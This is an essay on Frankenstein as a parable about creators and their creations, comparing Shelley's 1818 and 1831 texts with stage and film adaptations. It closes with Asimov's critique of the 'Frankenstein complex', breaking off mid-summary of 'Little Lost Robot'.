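# Frankenstein as a parable about creators and the minds they create

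## What happens in Shelley's novel, and whom does it blame?

*Frankenstein; Or, The Modern Prometheus* is a novel by the English writer Mary Shelley (1797–1851). Its main character, a student named Victor Frankenstein, makes a living being out of dead matter, deserts it the same night, and eventually loses his family, his closest friend and his own life. Critics usually call the unnamed being the Creature, though people have long called it by its maker's name, "Frankenstein".

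Readers have treated the story as a parable about inventors and their inventions for two centuries, but they disagree about its lesson. Some think Victor was wrong to make the Creature at all (the overreaching reading), while others think he was wrong to desert it once it was alive (the abandonment reading). Which reading fits better depends partly on the edition, because Shelley revised the book in 1831.

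Mary Shelley began *Frankenstein* near Geneva in the summer of 1816, when she was eighteen. Cold, wet weather kept her indoors with the poet Percy Bysshe Shelley (her future husband), Lord Byron and Byron's physician John Polidori. They read German ghost stories, and Byron proposed that each of them write one. The London firm of Lackington published hers anonymously on 1 January 1818, in a printing of 500 copies. Percy had negotiated the contract, and early reviewers took him for the author, according to the notes by students and staff at Marymount University in their edition of *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus*. Shelley dedicated the book to her father, William Godwin, a political philosopher who held that circumstances form people's characters. The Creature uses much the same idea to defend itself.

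### The story

The novel has three nested narrators. Robert Walton, an explorer, writes to his sister from a ship bound for the North Pole. His crew rescues a half-frozen man, Victor, from the ice. Victor tells Walton the story of his life, which includes the Creature's account of its own, so almost everything the Creature says reaches the reader through Victor. Walton meets the Creature himself only in the last pages.

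Victor grows up in Geneva with parents who, by his account, could not have been more tender. As a boy he reads the alchemists. At the University of Ingolstadt a chemistry lecturer, M. Waldman, wins him over to modern science, and after two years he begins to study where life comes from. He examines decaying bodies in vaults and charnel houses until he discovers how to animate dead matter. The small size of human parts slows him down, so he abandons his first plan and makes the being about eight feet tall. He works alone and in secret, and stops writing home. On a November night the Creature opens its eyes. Victor had chosen its features for their beauty, but seeing them move horrifies him and he runs from the room. Later the Creature comes to his bedside, mutters something and stretches out a hand, and Victor runs again. When he finds his rooms empty the next day, he claps his hands for joy.

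The Creature wanders into the forest, hardly able to tell one sense from another. It learns about fire by putting its hand in the embers. Villagers stone it, and it hides in a hovel built against the cottage of the De Lacys, an exiled French family. It watches them through a chink in the wall for about a year and learns from them to speak and read. It finds *Paradise Lost*, Plutarch's *Lives* and Goethe's *Werther* in a lost bag, and Victor's laboratory journal in the pocket of the clothes it took from Ingolstadt. It presents itself to the family's blind father, who receives it kindly, but his son Felix comes home and beats it with a stick. The family flees, and the Creature burns the cottage. On the road to Geneva it drags a drowning girl out of a river, and a man who sees it with her shoots it.

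Near Geneva the Creature strangles Victor's young brother William and plants evidence on Justine Moritz, a family servant, whom the court puts to death. Victor guesses the truth but does not tell the judges, because he expects them to think he is mad. On a glacier above Chamonix the Creature tells him its story and demands a female companion. Victor agrees and starts work on an island in Orkney, but then tears the unfinished female apart. The Creature kills Victor's friend Henry Clerval and, on Victor's wedding night, his bride Elizabeth. Victor's father dies of grief. Victor hunts the Creature into the Arctic and dies aboard Walton's ship. The Creature mourns over the body, tells Walton that it will burn itself to death, and goes off across the ice.

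### The Creature's case against its maker

On the glacier, the Creature argues that it was good at first and that misery, at the hands of nearly everyone it met, made it violent: "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend." It blames Victor for this misery because he made it and then left it. A maker owes his creature care, it argues, so Victor owes it a remedy. Because no human being will live with it, the remedy must be a companion of its own kind.

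The Creature's complaint echoes the epigraph on the 1818 title page, taken from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which Adam asks God after the Fall, "Did I request thee, Maker, from my clay / To mould me man?" Adam goes on to answer that he accepted the garden and enjoyed it, so he cannot now quarrel with the terms. The Creature cannot give the same answer. It reads Milton's poem as history and notes that Adam came from God's hands happy and under his maker's care, while it was "wretched, helpless, and alone". Satan seems to it a closer match, though even Satan had companions.

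Victor accepts that he has a duty to the creature, but he thinks other duties outweigh it. On the glacier he feels for the first time "what the duties of a creator towards his creature were", and on his deathbed he says again that he was bound to secure its happiness as far as he could.

The Creature's claim that it was originally good has fair support. It stops taking the De Lacys' food once it sees that they are hungry, cuts their firewood at night, and clears their snow. This is the Creature's own account, given in its defense, and Victor warns Walton about its eloquence. But Victor also shows Walton copies of the family's letters, so the Creature at least did not invent the family.

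It is harder to say whether misery *made* the Creature violent. While Felix is beating it, the Creature knows that it could tear him limb from limb, but it holds back, so it can control its rage even under about the worst provocation it ever meets. When it comes upon William, it plans to carry the boy off and raise him as a friend, because it thinks so young a child will have no prejudices. William screams and says who his father is. The Creature answers, "you shall be my first victim", and takes him by the throat. It says that it wanted to silence him, but it threatens him before it grabs him, and it exults over his body.

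The creature's framing of Justine is worse than its killing of William. She has done it no harm and has never seen it. It slips a portrait taken from William's body into her dress because, it says, women like her smile on everyone but it, and it credits "the lessons of Felix, and the sanguinary laws of man" with teaching it how to do this. Fury might account for the killing, but the framing took a plan, some grasp of how courts work, and the choice of a victim. The creature's misery may explain what it did to Justine but does not excuse it.

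The Creature comes close to conceding as much. Over Victor's corpse, it calls itself the slave of an impulse it detested, but soon afterwards it describes evil as an element it had "willingly chosen". It tells Walton that his abhorrence cannot equal its own. But it refuses to be thought "the only criminal, when all human kind sinned against me", and asks why nobody hates Felix, or the man who shot it after it saved a girl. I think the Creature's smaller claim, that it is not the only one to blame, holds despite the murders.

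 Victor's debt to the Creature was real before the first killing, and the killings change only what he can safely pay.

### Why Victor destroys the female

The Creature promises that if Victor makes it a companion, the two will go to "the vast wilds of South America", live on acorns and berries, and never come near people again. Victor agrees, believing that justice to both the Creature and his fellow humans requires it. Months later, with the female half built, he realizes that the Creature's promise to keep away from mankind does not bind her. She will be "a thinking and reasoning animal" and may refuse "a compact made before her creation". According to *a thinking and reasoning animal*, a University of Pennsylvania scholarly note on the phrase, Victor's greatest worry is that his creation will be beyond his control, and he doubts whether the new race, especially its female member, can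 be trusted with free will.

His other fears follow from that one. She may be crueller than the Creature, the two may hate each other, or she may leave him for better-looking human men. If they do get on, they will have children, "a race of devils" who might make human existence "precarious and full of terror". He then sees the Creature grinning at the window and rips her body apart, acting out of rage as well as reasoning. As he is dying, he defends the decision by saying that his duties to humanity weighed more because they "included a greater proportion of happiness or misery". He never considers making a female who could not bear children, which would have removed his gravest fear, though not the others.

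Two biologists have put numbers on the fear of descendants. Dominy and Yeakel, in *Frankenstein and the Horrors of Competitive Exclusion*, apply a principle that Pacific Standard's *Victor Frankenstein* states roughly as follows: two species that compete for the same resources cannot coexist if one has the slightest advantage. Ecologists did not define it formally until the 1930s, as Dominy points out in Dartmouth's *New Horrors in Frankenstein* (2016). The four-page paper appeared in the journal *BioScience* in February 2017, and a catalogue record for *Frankenstein and the Horrors of Competitive Exclusion* gives its method as the Lotka–Volterra competition framework. In its textbook form, the framework is a pair of equations:

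dH/dt = r₁H × (1 − (H + aC) / K₁)

dC/dt = r₂C × (1 − (C + bH) / K₂)

H and C are the numbers of humans and creatures, and r₁ and r₂ are their growth rates. K₁ and K₂ are the populations that the land could feed if each species lived there alone. The term a measures how much one extra creature reduces the resources available to humans, compared with one extra human, and b measures the reverse. A few creatures can multiply among a full human population if K₂ is larger than bK₁. They eventually displace humans completely if aK₂ is also larger than K₁. When both conditions hold, the size of the founding group affects only how long this takes.

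Dominy and Yeakel started with a single pair of creatures and the human population densities of 1816. Dominy said, in remarks that Newser's *Scientists* reprinted, that humans could die out in as little as 4,000 years. The worst case was South America, where the Creature had offered to go and where the creatures would meet few human competitors. Dominy and Yeakel call Victor's decision "prudent".

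The result depends heavily on the traits the modeller assumes the creatures have. In the novel, they have some advantages, since the Creature bears cold well and thrives on coarse food. But a diet of acorns and berries also overlaps less with human farming, which lowers the competition coefficient a, and if a is small enough the two species can live side by side. The equations also ignore inbreeding and bad luck, which matter a lot in a population of two. Victor feared malice, but competitive exclusion doesn't require it, so a race of gentle vegetarians could do the same damage. The model provides a better reason for refusing than Victor's own, but it doesn't change what he still owed the Creature he had already made.

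### What changed between 1818 and 1831

The 1831 text appeared in a series called Standard Novels, with Shelley's name on it and a new introduction in which she wrote that she had "changed no portion of the story, nor introduced any new ideas". The Marymount annotators call this somewhat disingenuous, and the passages support that judgment. The two editions can be easy to confuse online. For example, a Michigan Technological University course page headed "1818" carries an extract adapted from the 1831 edition. Project Gutenberg lists the 1818 text as eBook 41445 and the 1831 text as eBook 42324.

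The largest changes between the 1818 and 1831 editions concern Victor's freedom to choose. In both, he sees lightning destroy an oak when he is about fifteen. In 1818 his father explains electricity to him and builds a small electrical machine and a kite. The boy loses faith in the alchemists, misses most of a lecture course by accident, and drifts. In 1831 a visiting man of science explains electricity instead, and Victor abandons natural science for mathematics. He seems to have escaped, but "Destiny was too potent, and her immutable laws had decreed" his ruin. The 1831 edition also gives fate a larger role in his response to Waldman's lecture. In 1818 he leaves it "highly pleased" and calls on the professor that evening. In 1831 he hears the words of fate in it and feels as if his soul were grappling with an enemy.

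Shelley also rewrote a conversation aboard Walton's ship. In the 1818 edition, Victor listens to Walton's plans for the voyage and suggests some useful changes. In the 1831 edition, Walton says that one man's life matters little compared with the knowledge he seeks, and Victor groans and asks whether Walton shares his madness.

The Marymount annotators say that Victor's own hubris is to blame in the 1818 edition, and that in 1831 he is at the mercy of fate or chance. This slightly overstates the difference, because the Victor of 1818 already tells Walton that "nothing can alter my destiny", which is a convenient belief for him. Shelley gave him much more of this talk in 1831 and also made him less sane. A commentator on Hypothesis, a web annotation service, observes that the revision ties his physical decline during the work more clearly to a mental one. Another Hypothesis note traces the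 change to the Thomas copy, a copy of the first edition that Shelley corrected by hand, where she was already rethinking his extreme states as a form of madness. The added emphasis on fate and madness makes Victor harder to blame for anything, including deserting his creature.

In the 1818 edition, Elizabeth is Victor's cousin, the daughter of his father's dead sister, and she joins the household when her own father remarries. In the 1831 edition, she is the orphan of a Milanese nobleman. Victor's mother finds her living with a poor family near Lake Como and brings her home as a present for her son, who looks on her as his to protect and cherish. This change removes the marriage between cousins. It also makes Victor look worse, because his parents take in a stranger's child while he turns away the one being that owes its life to him. The Marymount annotators note that the revision also cuts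 Elizabeth's more independent thoughts and her indictment of the justice system over Justine's case.

Shelley's introduction to the 1831 *Frankenstein* did most to fix the popular moral that people shouldn't play God. She describes a waking dream of a "pale student of unhallowed arts" kneeling beside the thing he had put together, and calls it supremely frightful for anyone "to mock the stupendous mechanism of the Creator of the world". The 1818 preface, which Percy wrote in her voice, contains nothing like that. But even in the 1831 dream, the student deserts his creation directly after making it, hoping that the spark of life will go out if left to itself.

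### Overreaching or abandonment

Victor's own words support reading the novel as a warning against overreaching. He tells Walton to learn from his example "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge". He admits the vanity of the project: "A new species would bless me as its creator and source". The Creature, too, wants its body burned so that no "curious and unhallowed wretch" can learn from the remains how to make another.

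Victor's own judgments are a poor guide to whom the novel blames, however. When Walton's sailors, trapped in the ice, ask to turn south once it opens, Victor calls them cowards and urges them on to glory. Walton gives way because his crew insists, and he resents it. Just before he dies, Victor advises Walton to avoid ambition, then takes it back because "another may succeed". By then he has reviewed his conduct and does not find it "blameable". The 1818 preface also warns readers against taking the hero's opinions for the author's convictions. Even Victor's rule about dangerous learning condemns only study that weakens a person's affections, and his evidence is that he stopped writing to his father, so the fault he describes is neglect.

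The abandonment reading starts from Victor's neglect of the Creature. The American political theorist Langdon Winner, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), described Victor as a man who creates something new and then tries hard to forget it, with no thought for how it is to live among people. The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued more sharply in "Love Your Monsters" (2011) that Victor's crime was leaving the Creature to itself. He added that people who go on deploring Victor's hubris repeat his mistake, because they too would rather renounce their creations than look after them. Several scenes in the novel support this reading. The Creature stretches out a hand at Victor's bedside, Victor claps for joy the next day when he finds it gone, and on the glacier he admits that a creator has duties to his creature. Later, the blind De Lacy tells the Creature that driving a man out, even a criminal,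 can only make him desperate.

A loving maker might have changed nothing, though, because everyone who can see the Creature recoils from it. Villagers, cottagers and a child of William's age do so without any prompting from Victor, and the Creature itself calls the human senses "insurmountable barriers" to living with people. This objection is weaker than it looks, because nobody in the book tries to help the Creature gain acceptance. The Creature later thinks it should have let the old man get used to it, then shown itself to the rest of the family gradually, once they were ready. A maker willing to vouch for it could have arranged such an introduction on the first day.

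Some of Victor's faults are neither overreaching nor abandonment. He made the Creature gigantic because working with small parts would have slowed him down. He saw that it was ugly before he finished it. He told no one, so nobody could advise him beforehand or believe him later, when Justine's life depended on it. A critic could think it permissible in principle to make such a being, and unforgivable to desert it, and still hold that Victor did the work badly. On the whole, the 1818 text supports the abandonment reading better than the overreaching one. The 1831 revisions strengthen the overreaching reading, but they keep Victor's flight, the Creature's outstretched hand and its speeches.

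### Older stories of made beings

Shelley's subtitle refers to Prometheus, the Titan of Greek myth. In one version he moulds the first men, and in the better-known one he gives them fire, for which Zeus has him chained to a rock. The comparison fits the reading of Victor as an overreacher, because Prometheus offends the gods and suffers for it. It also fits the reading that blames Victor for neglecting the Creature. The Marymount annotators, following the classicist Norman Austin, point out that Hesiod's Prometheus is a benefactor and caretaker of mankind, which Victor never is to the Creature. In Ovid's story of Pygmalion, a sculptor falls in love with his statue, Venus brings it to life, and he marries it. In Jewish tradition, the golem is a clay or earth figure that a holy man brings to life, in many versions with sacred letters or a name of God.

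In all of these stories, a god or a sacred formula supplies the life. Victor uses natural philosophy, the term then for physical science. He gives up on raising ghosts and goes to lectures on chemistry, then to the dissecting room, and he insists that the stages of his discovery were "distinct and probable". The 1818 preface opens by saying that "Dr. Darwin" (the physician Erasmus Darwin, Charles's grandfather) and some German physiologists had thought such an event "not of impossible occurrence". Shelley disclaims any serious belief in it. Still, the premise makes Victor wholly responsible, because no god takes part.

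The made beings in older stories say little. Pygmalion's statue blushes at his kiss but does not speak. In the Talmud, Rabbi Zeira speaks to a man whom another sage has made and, because it does not answer, tells it to return to dust. The nearest precedent for the Creature is Milton's Adam, who complains to his maker but then withdraws the complaint. The Creature, unlike the mute monster of the films, argues its case for six chapters in the middle of the book, answers Victor's objections, and persuades him for a time.

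## How did the stage and film versions change the story?

Richard Brinsley Peake, the first playwright to put the Creature on stage, took away its speech. In his *Presumption; or, The Fate of Frankenstein* (1823), T. P. Cooke played it in mime, with light blue skin. The law reserved ordinary spoken drama for a few London theatres and left the others music, mime and spectacle, so a silent monster suited the English Opera House. Peake also added a comic servant, Fritz, who peeps through the laboratory window as his master cries "It lives!" In the play, bad treatment makes the Creature violent. It approaches Frankenstein "with gestures of conciliation", and he threatens it with a sword. Later Felix De Lacey shoots it and it burns the cottage. It kills William and Agatha De Lacey, whom Frankenstein loves, and an avalanche buries both maker and Creature. But the theatre's playbill for the first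 night, 28 July 1823, gave the moral as "the fatal consequence of that presumption which attempts to penetrate, beyond prescribed depths" into nature's mysteries. Chemers, in *Presumption*, finds the same crime, taking over God's role as creator, in the later plays and films.

Some of the audience disagreed with the playbill. The *Times* reviewer wanted a plainer moral and disliked the Creature's gentle moments. The *Examiner*'s critic objected to calling the pursuit of attainable knowledge impious, and half-seriously took the play for a satire on how the British ruled Ireland, making people into monsters and then shooting them for it. This is close to the abandonment reading that Langdon Winner gave a century and a half later.

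Shelley saw the play on 29 August 1823. She thought the story "not well managed" but admired Cooke, and she liked the row of dashes that stood for the Creature's name on the playbill. The play may have influenced her 1831 revision of the novel, in which Victor calls the Creature "the living monument of presumption". According to Romantic Circles' editorial note on the phrase, *the living monument of presumption*, she must have had Peake's title in mind. *It lives!*, an article on the nineteenth-century stage versions, extends the argument to the 1831 revisions more generally. The evidence for that is thinner, because Shelley had already begun to rework Victor's state of mind in the Thomas copy, which she gave away in Italy before she came home and saw the play.

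Later adapters kept returning to the points Peake had changed: whether the Creature can speak, what makes it violent, what happens to its maker, and what the audience should learn from the ending.

### A monster made by evil thoughts

The Edison Manufacturing Company released the first film of the story on 18 March 1910. J. Searle Dawley wrote and directed it, and it runs about 16 minutes at the projection speed of the time. Frankenstein, a student, mixes chemicals in a huge cauldron, and the Creature takes shape in the fumes. To create this effect, the crew burned a dummy while moving its arms and head, then ran the footage backwards. The film is silent, and none of its title cards has dialogue for the Creature.

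According to the studio's synopsis in its catalogue, the *Edison Kinetogram*, Frankenstein could make the monster only because he had "allowed his normal mind to be overcome by evil and unnatural thoughts". The Creature follows him home "with the devotion of a dog" and is jealous of his fiancée. It snatches her rose from his coat and throws him to the floor, then sees itself in a mirror and flees. On the wedding night it returns, terrifies the bride and overpowers Frankenstein. Finally it stands before a large mirror, holds out its arms and fades away, leaving only its reflection. Frankenstein comes in and sees the monster in the glass instead of himself, until his love for his bride drives the image out and his own reflection returns.

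In the 1910 film, the Creature is its maker's double. The Public Domain Review's *Frankenstein (1910)* describes it that way, and also as violent by design, unlike Shelley's Creature, which starts out innocent and learns violence from people's prejudice. "Violent by design" is too strong, because the film's Creature kills nobody and mostly wants to be near the man who made it.

The film removed much of the novel's concern with what Frankenstein owes the Creature, although the studio said its changes only removed what moviegoers would find repulsive. If the Creature is part of Frankenstein's own mind, Frankenstein has deserted no one and owes no one a remedy, and he can resolve the problem by becoming a better husband. Only the Creature's outstretched arms still suggest a being with a claim on him.

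The 1910 film probably had little influence on later adaptations, because for decades hardly anyone could see it. It therefore seems unlikely to have contributed to the more violent ones, such as *The Curse of Frankenstein* (1957), although The Public Domain Review suggests it may be partly to blame. Mashon (2018) recounts in *The First Film Version of Frankenstein, Newly Restored!* that a Wisconsin collector, Alois Dettlaff, acquired the one surviving print in the 1950s and did not realize what he had until the American Film Institute listed the film among its most wanted lost titles in 1980. The Library of Congress bought Dettlaff's collection in 2014 and released a restoration in 2018.

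### The stolen brain

Most people's picture of the Creature comes from James Whale's *Frankenstein*, which Universal released in November 1931. Universal had made a large profit on *Dracula* earlier that year and wanted another horror film. It bought the rights to John L. Balderston's American adaptation of a 1927 British play by Peggy Webling. The film follows Webling in swapping the novel's first names, so the maker is Henry Frankenstein and his friend is Victor. In her play, Frankenstein also names the Creature after himself, which must have encouraged the popular confusion between the two. The film's opening credits show a question mark in place of Boris Karloff's name as the actor playing the Creature, much as the playbill for the 1823 stage version used dashes in place of the Creature's name.

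Before the story starts in the 1931 film, the actor Edward Van Sloan steps out from behind a curtain to warn the audience that Henry Frankenstein tried to make a man "without reckoning upon God". When the Creature's hand moves, Henry shouts that he now knows what it feels like to be God. Up to this point, the film strongly supports reading the story as a warning against overreaching.

The film also adds the theft of a brain to Shelley's story. Henry needs one for the body he has assembled, so he sends his assistant Fritz, now a hunchback, to steal it from the medical school where Henry's former teacher, Dr. Waldman, lectures. Waldman has just shown his class a normal brain beside a criminal's. Fritz damages the normal one and takes the criminal's.

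Shelley's Creature blames its violence on ill-treatment, but the film's criminal brain makes that explanation unnecessary. The Creature would be dangerous from the start, however anyone treated it. The only mistake would be Fritz's, and Henry's only duty to the Creature would be to kill it quickly. The brain also undercuts Van Sloan's warning about creating life without regard for God. If the brain was the only problem, the experiment might have gone well with a more careful assistant.

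Karloff's performance makes it hard to believe that a criminal brain explains the Creature's violence. The Creature sits when Henry tells it to, and when he opens the roof, it reaches up as if to grasp the sunlight. When Fritz comes in with a torch, the Creature panics. Henry and Waldman mistake its fear for an attack and chain it in a dungeon. Robert Florey, the film's first director, had planned the Creature as a plain killing machine, but James Whale took over and cast Karloff.

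The killings also fit the novel's explanation better than the film's. The Creature hangs Fritz, who has tormented it with fire, and strangles Waldman, who is preparing to dissect it alive. By a lake it meets a little girl, Maria, who isn't afraid of it and teaches it to float flowers. When the flowers run out, it throws her in, apparently expecting her to float too, and she drowns. A being with a healthy brain might have done all of this if it were a few days old and very strong. The Creature also enters the bedroom of Henry's fiancée, Elizabeth, on her wedding day. This is harder to excuse, since she has done nothing to it and Whale gives it no clear reason for going there. When Waldman tells Henry that the stolen brain was a criminal's, Henry answers that it is only dead tissue. Much of the film supports Henry's view, though Waldman thinks it foolish.

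Many early audiences never saw the second half of the lake scene, which is the best evidence for the Creature's innocence. Censors in Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and New York cut it, and they also objected to Henry's line about being God. Kansas asked for 32 cuts, which together would have removed half the film, but settled for fewer. Universal later cut the original negative to satisfy the stricter Production Code that Hollywood enforced from 1934. In the shortened version, the Creature reaches for Maria, and the audience next sees her father carrying her body through the village. Viewers had to guess what had happened in between, and they were likely to guess deliberate murder or something worse. The missing footage turned up in a British archive in the early 1980s, and modern prints include it.

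The villagers hunt the Creature to an old windmill. It throws Henry from the top, the sails break his fall, and the mob burns the mill with the Creature inside. The film ends with Henry recovering at home while his father drinks to a future grandchild. Shelley's Victor loses nearly everyone he loves and then dies, but Henry gets his wedding and his inheritance, even though his assistant, his teacher and a farmer's daughter have died because of his experiment. The Creature never speaks a word in its own defence, though it learns a few in Whale's 1935 sequel, *Bride of Frankenstein*.

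### Two actors exchange roles

Nick Dear's stage version, which Danny Boyle directed at the National Theatre in London in 2011, restored the Creature's arguments. Dear cut Walton and most of Victor's early life and began with the Creature's birth. The audience watched it learn to use its body, saw a mob chase it and beggars beat it, and got to know it long before they knew Victor. Shelley's readers get the Creature's story only through Victor, but Dear's audience saw the events for themselves and had less reason to doubt them.

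In Dear's play, the blind De Lacey spends a year teaching the Creature to speak and read, so Victor faces an educated opponent when they meet on Mont Blanc. The Creature asks for a mate, promises to leave humanity alone and threatens to ruin Victor if he refuses. Victor agrees, partly because the problem interests him. He gets further than he does in the novel. The female can already walk, in a kind of trance, when he destroys her.

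Dear's Creature is still violent. When De Lacey's son and daughter-in-law drive it out, it burns the cottage with the whole family inside, including the old man who taught it, whereas in the novel the family has already left. It kills the boy William, and on the wedding night it rapes and murders Elizabeth after telling her that it has learned hatred from men and lying from its master. Dear gives the abandonment reading its fullest stage treatment, but he also makes the Creature's crimes worse than Shelley did. This is a fair test of the reading, because anyone who still pities the Creature at the end must do so knowing what it did to Elizabeth.

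In Boyle's National Theatre production, Benedict Cumberbatch and Jonny Lee Miller swapped the roles of Victor and the Creature on successive nights. Boyle wanted the two parts to count equally, so that maker and Creature would look like versions of one another. The idea depended on people seeing the play twice. The National Theatre made that easier by broadcasting it to cinemas on 17 and 24 March 2011 and bringing both casts back in later seasons. Around 800,000 people saw it on screen.

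Reviewers generally liked the staging and the two leads better than the dialogue. Michael Billington of the *Guardian* compared the play to *The Tempest* rewritten from Caliban's point of view, which describes the change of perspective well. Others treated the role swap as a contest, and in 2018 the *Los Angeles Times* still asked which actor made the better monster. Cumberbatch and Miller shared both the Olivier and the *Evening Standard* award for best actor, but the Critics' Circle gave its award to Cumberbatch alone.

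Neither Victor nor the Creature dies in the play. In the Arctic, the Creature thinks that Victor is dead and begs his forgiveness, then revives him with wine and tells him that it loves him. Victor replies that he does not know how to love. He insists on continuing the chase, and the Creature leads him into the fog. In this version, Victor's failing began before the night he ran away, because he made something that needed love when he had none to give.

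### A father and his son

The Mexican director Guillermo del Toro first saw Whale's film when he was seven, and decided that Karloff's Creature was "my personal avatar and my personal messiah". He described this in an October 2025 NPR interview, which KPBS published as *Filmmaker Guillermo del Toro says 'I'd rather die' than use generative AI*. His own *Frankenstein*, which Netflix released that autumn, has two narrators. Victor (Oscar Isaac) tells his story to the captain of a Danish ship stuck in the Arctic ice. Then the Creature (Jacob Elordi) climbs aboard and tells the captain the rest. Unlike Shelley's Creature, it gives its whole account first-hand, while Victor is still alive.

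Del Toro's Victor does not run away at first. He keeps the Creature in his tower and tries to teach it, but the only word it learns from him is "Victor". He loses patience and begins to treat it as his own brutal father treated him. He blames it for a death it did not cause, then sets fire to the tower with the Creature inside. He does harm by staying for a while, although the abandonment reading usually implies that he should have stayed. His duty therefore has to be to care for the Creature well, and he has no idea how. Elizabeth, who is engaged to his brother in this version, is briefly kind to the Creature and gets it to say her name.

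Del Toro told Netflix's magazine that he saw Victor and the Creature as "two sides of a mirror" (DiLillo, 2025, *Guillermo del Toro Finds Beauty in the Beast in Frankenstein*). DiLillo calls the film a story of parenthood, and its ending supports that reading. The Creature has discovered that it cannot die, even by dynamite, so it faces being alone forever. On the ship, the two make peace and call each other "father" and "son" before Victor dies. The Creature then pushes the ship free of the ice, the captain gives up his expedition, and the Creature stands in the sunlight as Victor once taught it to.

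Del Toro makes this forgiveness easier than Shelley would have. His film has no Justine and no strangled child. William is a grown man who charges at the Creature, is fatally hurt, and calls Victor the monster before he dies. Elizabeth dies from a bullet Victor meant for the Creature. The Creature does attack the ship's crew, but the film removes the crimes that make Shelley's Creature so hard to defend and leaves Victor with nearly all the remaining guilt.

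In the NPR interview, del Toro also connected the story to AI. He wanted Victor's arrogance "to be similar in some ways to the tech bros", because Victor is "kind of blind, creating something without considering the consequences". He said his concern was "not artificial intelligence, but natural stupidity". When asked separately about his stance on AI, he said "I'd rather die", speaking as a filmmaker who has no interest in using generative tools.

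In ArtReview's *Guillermo del Toro’s Technological Sublime*, the critic Michelle Santiago Cortés wrote that every century has its arrogant tech bros and greedy profiteers, and she would not credit del Toro for adapting a novel as prescient as Shelley's. She wondered whether Shelley had already been criticizing such men rather than technology as a whole. She also pointed out how much del Toro enjoys machinery. He moved the story to the time of the Crimean War, gave Victor an arms manufacturer named Harlander as a patron, and staged the Creature's animation as a spectacle of steam, levers and lightning, though Shelley describes it only indirectly. Yet while promoting the film he led a Los Angeles audience in an obscene chant against AI. Santiago Cortés blamed the people who built AI rather than the technology itself.

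She and del Toro agree more than her tone suggests, since his phrase "natural stupidity" also blames people. The chant he led is hard to reconcile with that view, because it condemned a technology he had elsewhere said was not his real worry. The "tech bros" comparison works best for the first half of the film, in which Harlander offers unlimited money and then demands results within a week. It fits the ending less well, because Victor finally regrets how he treated his son, and a man could consider every consequence of an invention beforehand and still be cruel to it afterwards.

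### The versions side by side

| Version | Can the Creature speak? | What makes it violent? | What happens to its maker? | What does the ending teach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelley's novel (1818) | Yes, at length | Rejection, by its own account, though it also chooses evil | Dies in the Arctic | Disputed: do not make such a being, or do not desert it |
| Peake's play (1823) | No | Threats, then a gunshot | Dies with it in an avalanche | Do not pry into nature's mysteries |
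| Edison film (1910) | No | Its maker's evil thoughts, and jealousy | Marries happily | Love drives out evil thoughts |
| Whale's film (1931) | No | Officially a criminal's brain; on screen, mostly fear and ill-treatment | Survives and marries | Do not play God, though the maker escapes lightly |
| Dear's play (2011) | Yes, and it debates Victor | Rejection and a broken promise | Lives on, still chasing it | A maker who cannot love ruins both lives |
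| Del Toro's film (2025) | Yes, and it narrates half the film | A cruel maker and frightened strangers | Dies after they make peace | A bad father can ask forgiveness, and his son can grant it |

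## Was Asimov right that the story misleads people about machines?

By 1931, when Whale's film came out, American magazines were printing much the same story about metal robots. Isaac Asimov (1920–1992), a Brooklyn schoolboy who later became a biochemist and a famous science fiction writer, read these magazines and soon tired of the plot. In *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he mocked it by writing "robots were created and destroyed their creator" three times in a row.

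Asimov called the fear behind these stories the Frankenstein complex. In a 1985 book that Aberystwyth University quotes, he defined it as "the unreasoning human fear of robots". He blamed much of it on Shelley's novel and the plays and films that followed.

### Asimov's argument

Asimov objected to the plot because people who make dangerous things usually think about the danger. Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves. He saw a robot as "simply another artifact", so building one trespassed on God's territory no more than building a staircase did. If robots ever came to think, engineers would have designed the way they think and put safeguards in. Asimov admitted that the safeguards "may not be perfect" and that a robot might still hurt someone, but he thought an engineer could find the reason. He regarded the plot in which every robot revolts as superstition,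 a retelling of the legend of Faust, who bargains with the devil for knowledge and suffers for it.

The safeguards in Asimov's own stories are the Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two laws. Greg Bear, in *All the Robots and Isaac Asimov*, says the editor John W. Campbell presented the laws to Asimov in December 1940, claiming to have found them in Asimov's existing stories. They first appeared together in "Runaround" in March 1942.

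Asimov's argument works well against the magazine plot, but it describes Shelley's novel badly. He wrote that Frankenstein could at best create a "soulless intelligence", and that such an ambition deserved punishment. This is the moral of Peake's playbill and of the speech that opens Whale's film, but Shelley's Creature reads Milton and asks for a companion. Asimov knew the story better than his moral suggests, because a few paragraphs earlier he says that the monster finds no place in human society and turns on its maker in misery. In a later essay, which Mercaba's *Isaac Asimov* gives in Spanish, he went further, writing that Frankenstein abandoned the monster in terror and that the book justifies its anger. That comes close to the abandonment reading. Asimov had set out to replace stories in which robots turn on their creators for no purpose, and a being with a just grievance does not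 fit that plot.

Asimov's own early robots resemble the Creature before its first murder. In "Robot AL-76 Goes Astray" (1942), a robot built to work on the moon gets lost in the Virginia woods. It means no harm, but people scream and run, and one of them shoots at it.

Asimov was not the first to write about a harmless robot that frightened people. In January 1939 the brothers Earl and Otto Binder, writing as Eando Binder, published "I, Robot", a story about a kindly robot named Adam Link. The roboticist Robin Murphy, in Robohub's *The original “I, Robot” had a Frankenstein complex* (2022), describes how Adam finds a copy of *Frankenstein* and realizes why everyone is so cruel to him. Because of Adam Link and a few earlier robots, SF Encyclopedia's *Frankenstein Monster* calls Asimov's account of himself as a pioneer "a trifle disingenuous". Asimov had a partial answer, since he said in a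 later anthology that he had grown tired of robots that were "either unrealistically wicked or unrealistically noble", and Adam Link is certainly noble. Asimov added engineering. His robots behave well because someone built them to, so his readers could ask what would happen if someone built them differently.

### The robot that hid

Asimov introduced the term "Frankenstein complex" in "Little Lost Robot", which *Astounding* magazine printed in March 1947 and which he collected in *I, Robot* (1950). In the story, physicists at Hyper Base, a research station in space, sometimes expose themselves to small doses of gamma radiation, which do them no harm but wreck a robot's brain. The First Law makes the robots rush in to rescue them, so the robots either interrupt the work or destroy themselves. Ordering the robots to stay out doesn't work, because they put human safety above obedience. The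 government therefore has the manufacturer build a few robots with only half of the First Law, which forbids them to harm a human being but lets them stand by while one comes to harm. Everyone involved keeps this secret, because the government has always defended robots to the public by saying that the First Law is unbreakable.

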